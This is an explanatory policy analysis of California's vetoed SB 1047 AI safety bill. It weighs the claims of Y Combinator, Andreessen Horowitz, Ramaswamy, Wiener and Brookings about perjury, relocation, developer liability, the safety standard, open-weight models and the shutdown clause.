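Y Combinator's warning about jail for unforeseen misuse was based on the bill's perjury penalty. About 140 startups signed its letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* says the signatories included companies in healthcare and finance. Few such companies were likely to train a covered model, and only the developer of a covered model would have had to sign the certificate that carried the penalty.

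Under the July text, a developer had to submit a certificate within 30 days of releasing a covered model, and another every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate under penalty of perjury. It had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the developer was complying.

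In California, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true something they know is false. An officer who honestly failed to predict a misuse would not have committed perjury. Wiener was right to call Y Combinator's claim false, and Brookings agreed with him. Brookings added that prosecutors seldom charge perjury and win convictions even less often, because intent is hard to prove.

Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful in places. The introduction to Midha's interview warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could land a developer in jail, which was accurate if the developer did it knowingly. The official digest of the bill's then-current version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), stated that the bill expanded the crime of perjury. Wiener nevertheless called the firm "misleading" for stating that the bill would impose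 "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". He objected that this suggested startups were covered, but the sentence he quoted did not mention startups. Ramaswamy then misquoted it in his reply, replacing "model developers" with "startups and their founders", which made the firm's original statement look worse than it was.

Ramaswamy's argument was narrower than Y Combinator's. He accepted that perjury required knowledge of the relevant facts, and focused on officers having to swear to judgments with no settled answer, such as estimates of the size of a possible catastrophe or the chance that safeguards would fail. He predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative, and he cited research finding that analysts make worse decisions when financial disclosures are too long. He also expected the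 cost of outside lawyers to fall hardest on startups.

The worry about paperwork is reasonable, but Ramaswamy's claim that officers could face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" is much weaker. Even under his own account of the law, someone who omits a remote risk in good faith has not knowingly lied. Some critics warned Brookings that an ambitious prosecutor might have brought a weak case anyway, and the threat of one could have made executives cautious. Nobody can measure this because the clause never took effect.

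The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the August amendments removed the bill's only criminal penalty, which was for perjury. A senior officer would still have had to sign a statement containing nearly the same assessments, so the incentive to list too many risks would have remained. Brookings doubted that the change would matter much in practice, given how rare perjury convictions were. The change probably mattered more politically, since the bill that reached Newsom gave founders no new reason to fear prison.

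### Leaving California

Midha predicted that "most startups" would have to move to friendlier states or countries. Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would create a "massive incentive" to leave. Geek News Central (2024) quotes a warning that even a marginal shift of AI startups to other states would hurt California's budget, because the state relies heavily on capital gains taxes.

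Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California", wherever it had its headquarters, as the state's data privacy law did. Ramaswamy correctly objected that the text contained no such condition. The July version defined a developer as a person who trained a covered model, and a "person" as almost any individual, company or other private organization. Neither definition mentioned California. The final text, as LegiPlex reproduces it, didn't link either definition to the state.

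Moving out of California would not necessarily have freed a company from the bill. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so Ramaswamy concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving. But a company in Texas that sells access to its model in California is also acting in California. Foley & Lardner read the bill as covering developers who trained or provided covered models in the state. On that reading, a company would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices there to avoid the bill. It is harder to say whether California could have enforced duties that began before training started if all of the training took place elsewhere. Wiener could have made the bill's reach much clearer by putting his own phrase into it.

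Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state may not burden interstate trade far more than it benefits its own residents. He called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil", arguing that existing law already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. This is in tension with his claim that companies could avoid the bill by leaving California, because a law that applies only within the state disrupts business elsewhere less. The main recent case he cited was *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which most of the Supreme Court's justices endorsed weighing burdens against benefits. He did not mention that California won that case, and was allowed to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even when they were raised in other states. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no court had to decide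 how far that precedent would have protected it.

The two sides offered little evidence about whether companies would have moved. Ramaswamy noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost technology jobs. He also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, including Tesla, HP and Apple. These decisions all came before SB 1047, and none concerned AI safety rules. Wiener replied that San Francisco "quickly came roaring back" after people had predicted that Miami and Austin would replace it. The recovery shows that the city appeals to technology companies, but not how an AI developer would weigh the cost of this bill.

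Ramaswamy's more relevant example came from Europe, where Apple and Meta had said they would withhold some AI products because of EU rules. Regulation can change where companies offer their products, but withholding a product from a market is different from moving a company. Withholding products from California would have harmed users there more than the state's position as a home for AI startups.

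It is unclear whether SB 53 has driven any company out of California. The law would be a weak test of Midha's prediction either way, since its rules apply mainly to companies with large revenues and give startups little reason to leave. A company would also gain less by moving to New York than it would have in 2024, because New York now has its own AI safety law.

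## Developer liability and open-source models

SB 1047 put its duties on whoever trained a covered model, and Midha opposed that on principle. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law dealing only with people who misuse AI. Casado called developer liability a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. But Wiener had pointed out in July that developers were not immune to begin with, since anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law.

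Wiener was right about this. Taken literally, Midha's principle would have removed rights that injured people already had and given AI developers a protection that the carmakers in his comparison lack. Casado's history is more accurate as a description of regulation. Ramaswamy wrote that regulators usually step in when a company offers a product to consumers, and that even strict liability for defective products applies only to companies that sell or distribute them. SB 1047 would have departed from that practice by imposing duties before training began, including on models that nobody ever sold.

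Midha thought models were "no different than databases" and wanted the law to punish malicious users rather than developers. But the bill's critical harms included disasters caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in which case there may be no malicious user to punish.

### The safety standard

Midha complained in June that developers would have to "prove a negative", but the bill's text at the time required only "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty. The struck-out passages in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis show that developers could meet this standard in two ways. A safety protocol could give reasonable assurance that the model would have no hazardous capability, or that the developer's safeguards would prevent anyone from using such a capability to cause critical harm. A developer could therefore have released a model with a hazardous capability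 if the safeguards were good enough.

Midha's complaint was stronger for open-weight developers. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, so these developers could rarely have relied on them. That left the first route, which required tests to give reasonable assurance that the model would not even "come close to possessing" a hazardous capability, allowing for changes made after training. This standard did not require proof, but it was hard to meet with the testing methods of 2024.

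The June 20 amendments dropped the language about hazardous capabilities. The amended bill required developers to provide reasonable assurance that a model did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which left room for some risk. By August, Ramaswamy was making a different complaint from Midha's. He quoted the bill's definition of reasonable assurance and objected that it covered only what the phrase did not mean. He also pointed out that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. This was a better argument than the one about proving a negative, and it didn't depend on misreading the bill.

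According to Brookings, Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called it "virtually impossible" to certify that no use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. The bill did not require such certification, but Brookings agreed that it is hard to find out everything a model can do and that the industry was still working out how to test for it. This also makes it hard to know how much testing would give reasonable assurance.

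The August amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Brookings thought this probably asked less of developers but gave them more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. The California Legislature's final text told courts to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
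- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with other companies could have pushed a careless developer to catch up, but it would also have helped a developer defend weak precautions that the whole industry shared.

Legislators also narrowed the ban on releasing dangerous models. In July, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. According to the digests on CalMatters, this wording became "will cause or materially enable", so the ban would no longer have covered a model that gave an attacker only trivial help.

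### What the bill added to tort law

SB 1047 would have left existing tort claims in place and added the state's powers to them. Under the final text, the bill's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws. Wiener described the bill's liability as "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law", which was fair in regard to who could sue, since any injured person can bring a tort claim.

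| | Existing tort law | SB 1047, June 20 text | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue the developer? | Anyone harmed | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Did harm have to come first? | Generally yes | Not for fines; other remedies needed harm or an imminent risk | Main fines needed harm or an imminent risk; injunctions did not |
| What could a court order? | Mainly compensation | Fines, damages, injunctions, shutdown or deletion of the model | Fines, damages, injunctions and other relief the court thought appropriate |

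Ramaswamy argued that existing liability for software was limited. He cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 California case, for the rule that a contract between two parties can bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury or property damage. That rule matters to a business that loses money because its AI supplier's model performs badly, but it has little to do with victims of a biological attack, who would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. Some losses from a cyberattack on infrastructure would be purely economic, so existing law may have a gap there. Still, the case doesn't show that developers were generally safe from lawsuits.

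His claim that the bill created new obligations was stronger. Tort law doesn't require a company to hire an auditor, publish a safety protocol or maintain a way to shut a model down. A careful company might do all three, but failing to do them would not normally lead to a successful lawsuit unless someone got hurt. Brookings wrote that the bill "largely clarifies what reasonable care means", which understates how much it would have added.

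Ramaswamy also called the fines "massive". For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation was about 2 percent of the $500 million in damage needed to count as a critical harm. Compensation claims after a catastrophe would probably have been far larger. The fines would have mattered more for violations that caused little harm or, before August, none.

His warning about shutdown and deletion orders was more serious, because startups that built products on a covered model could have suddenly lost access to it. But under the June text, a court could order shutdown or deletion only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The final text no longer mentioned deletion by name. It also exempted the safety protocols and audit reports given to the Attorney General from public records requests, which he had complained would let competitors obtain confidential safety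 documents.

#### When the Attorney General could sue

Wiener also made a serious mistake about enforcement. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill's text as of July 1 did not support this. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, injunctions, damages and shutdown orders required harm or an imminent risk to public safety, a much lower bar than a catastrophe. The summary listed fines separately, without that condition. The claim that only the Attorney General could sue also became outdated two days later, when an amendment let the Labor Commissioner bring cases, as Orrick noted.

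Wiener wrote to ask his opponents to be accurate, but his letter was as wrong about developer liability as Midha was about the safety standard. Founders who relied on it would have thought a developer could ignore the safety rules without legal risk until a disaster happened.

Brookings correctly reported that, until August, the bill would have let the state sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. It considered the removal of this power the most significant amendment and wrote that it greatly weakened the bill. But it overstated the change by saying that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text allowed the main fines when a violation caused any death, injury, property damage or theft, and it let the Attorney General seek an injunction without first showing harm. The audit reports and safety protocols that the bill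 required would have helped the state find violations early enough to seek an injunction before harm occurred.

### Why open-weight developers were exposed

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, fix its safeguards and cut off a dangerous customer, but it gives up most of this control if it publishes the weights. Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

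Under SB 1047, the original developer would still have had responsibilities for the altered model. It would have had to test for the risks of modification before release, and it could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause a critical harm. Responsibility would have passed to the person making the changes only if they did enough fine-tuning to count as a developer. In the final bill, that meant spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning, about four million times the cost of stripping the safeguards.

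Lawmakers had trouble deciding when a developer's responsibility for modified versions of its model should end. According to Brookings, the May 16 version of the bill let people alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The June 5 text transferred responsibility once fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The June 20 text replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That was 30 percent of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

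Some of the best criticism of this rule came from the Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill. The committee noted that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety even after others had increased its training by nearly a third, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold starting in 2027, which would have left open-weight developers with the problem until then.

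Midha was therefore right that developers would have to answer for some changes made by other people, but wrong that they would be responsible for "any misuse". The safety duties concerned critical harms, and a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have violated them, whatever someone else later did with the model. His comparison with a modified car was weak because developers knew that other people could remove a model's safeguards in under an hour for a few dollars.

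The final text gave developers some further protection by excluding harms that their release of a model had not materially enabled, and harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. But it also voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so an open-source license could not have transferred the developer's responsibility to the people who downloaded the model.

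Brookings argued that the bill's effect on open release mattered only where tort law did not already require similar care. This argument leaves out the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce that ban before anyone was hurt. An open-weight developer would have had to make the model reasonably safe even without its safeguards, or keep the weights private. How reasonable that requirement seems depends mostly on whether one expects open-weight models to become able to help someone cause mass casualties.

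Wiener claimed he had written and amended the bill "to offer protections for open source". Ramaswamy replied that it contained none, and he was largely right. The June text gave the open-source community one of five seats on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division, and created an advisory committee that could recommend tax credits. The legislature would have had to pass any credits separately, and covered models would not have qualified for them. Ramaswamy also worried that the committee's guidelines would become extra rules the state could use against open-source developers. This was less likely, because the text limited those guidelines to models incapable of causing critical harms.

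### The shutdown clause

The "kill switch" dispute was over whether a developer had to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded. The June 5 text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and its copies on all computers "within the custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a company operating a computing cluster. It also excluded models released under a license that the developer did not grant case by case or negotiate separately, as is usual with open-source licenses. MultiState connected this exception to the worries of open-source supporters. The Chamber of Commerce found the wording too hard to interpret, and the Assembly privacy committee replaced the whole definition.

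The committee's version defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of three things: the training run, "a covered model", and every derivative "controlled by a developer".

Ramaswamy noticed that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. He concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was. His reading was plausible, because courts often assume that a legislature acts deliberately when it includes a limit in one place and omits it in another.

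But the bill's definition of a derivative included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded model is a copy, so the limit on derivatives would apply to it. On this reading, "a covered model" meant the developer's original, and developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly privacy committee clearly intended this, and wrote that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". This also seems the better reading of the text, but a company about to publish a $100 million model would understandably have wanted clearer wording.

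Wiener therefore described the committee's intention correctly but was wrong that the June amendment had made it "crystal clear". In one respect the amendment made things worse, because the earlier text had attached a limit to covered models themselves. Brookings went too far in writing that those earlier versions "unambiguously" required developer control, because the reference to cluster operators could have included a stranger's copy running on a rented cloud server.

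Read literally, the word "any" let a developer comply by being able to stop only a model's training, even if it could not turn off the finished model. The August amendments changed "any" to "all" and added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". These changes removed Ramaswamy's objection but made the requirement stricter for models that developers kept on their own servers. The final text also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

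Ramaswamy's other objections to the clause were weaker. He argued that developers would have to put a kill switch in every model because they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. But a company about to buy more than $100 million of computing power knows roughly how many operations it is paying for. He also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. The committee had explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and a company can turn off its own servers without hiding anything in the model's weights. The comparison made sense only if developers had to control other people's copies, and after August they clearly did not.

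### Open-weight models since the veto

As of December 2026, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Midha had warned that the bill would crush open-source research in the United States and help rival countries, but the bill never took effect, so it can't have caused the Chinese lead. The lead also doesn't show that the bill would have been harmless, because nobody knows which American companies would have kept their weights private to avoid the legal risk.

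It is also unclear how many of these models SB 1047 would have covered. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that even a highly capable open-weight model could have stayed below the compute threshold. Its developer would then have had no duties under the bill and could still have published the weights.
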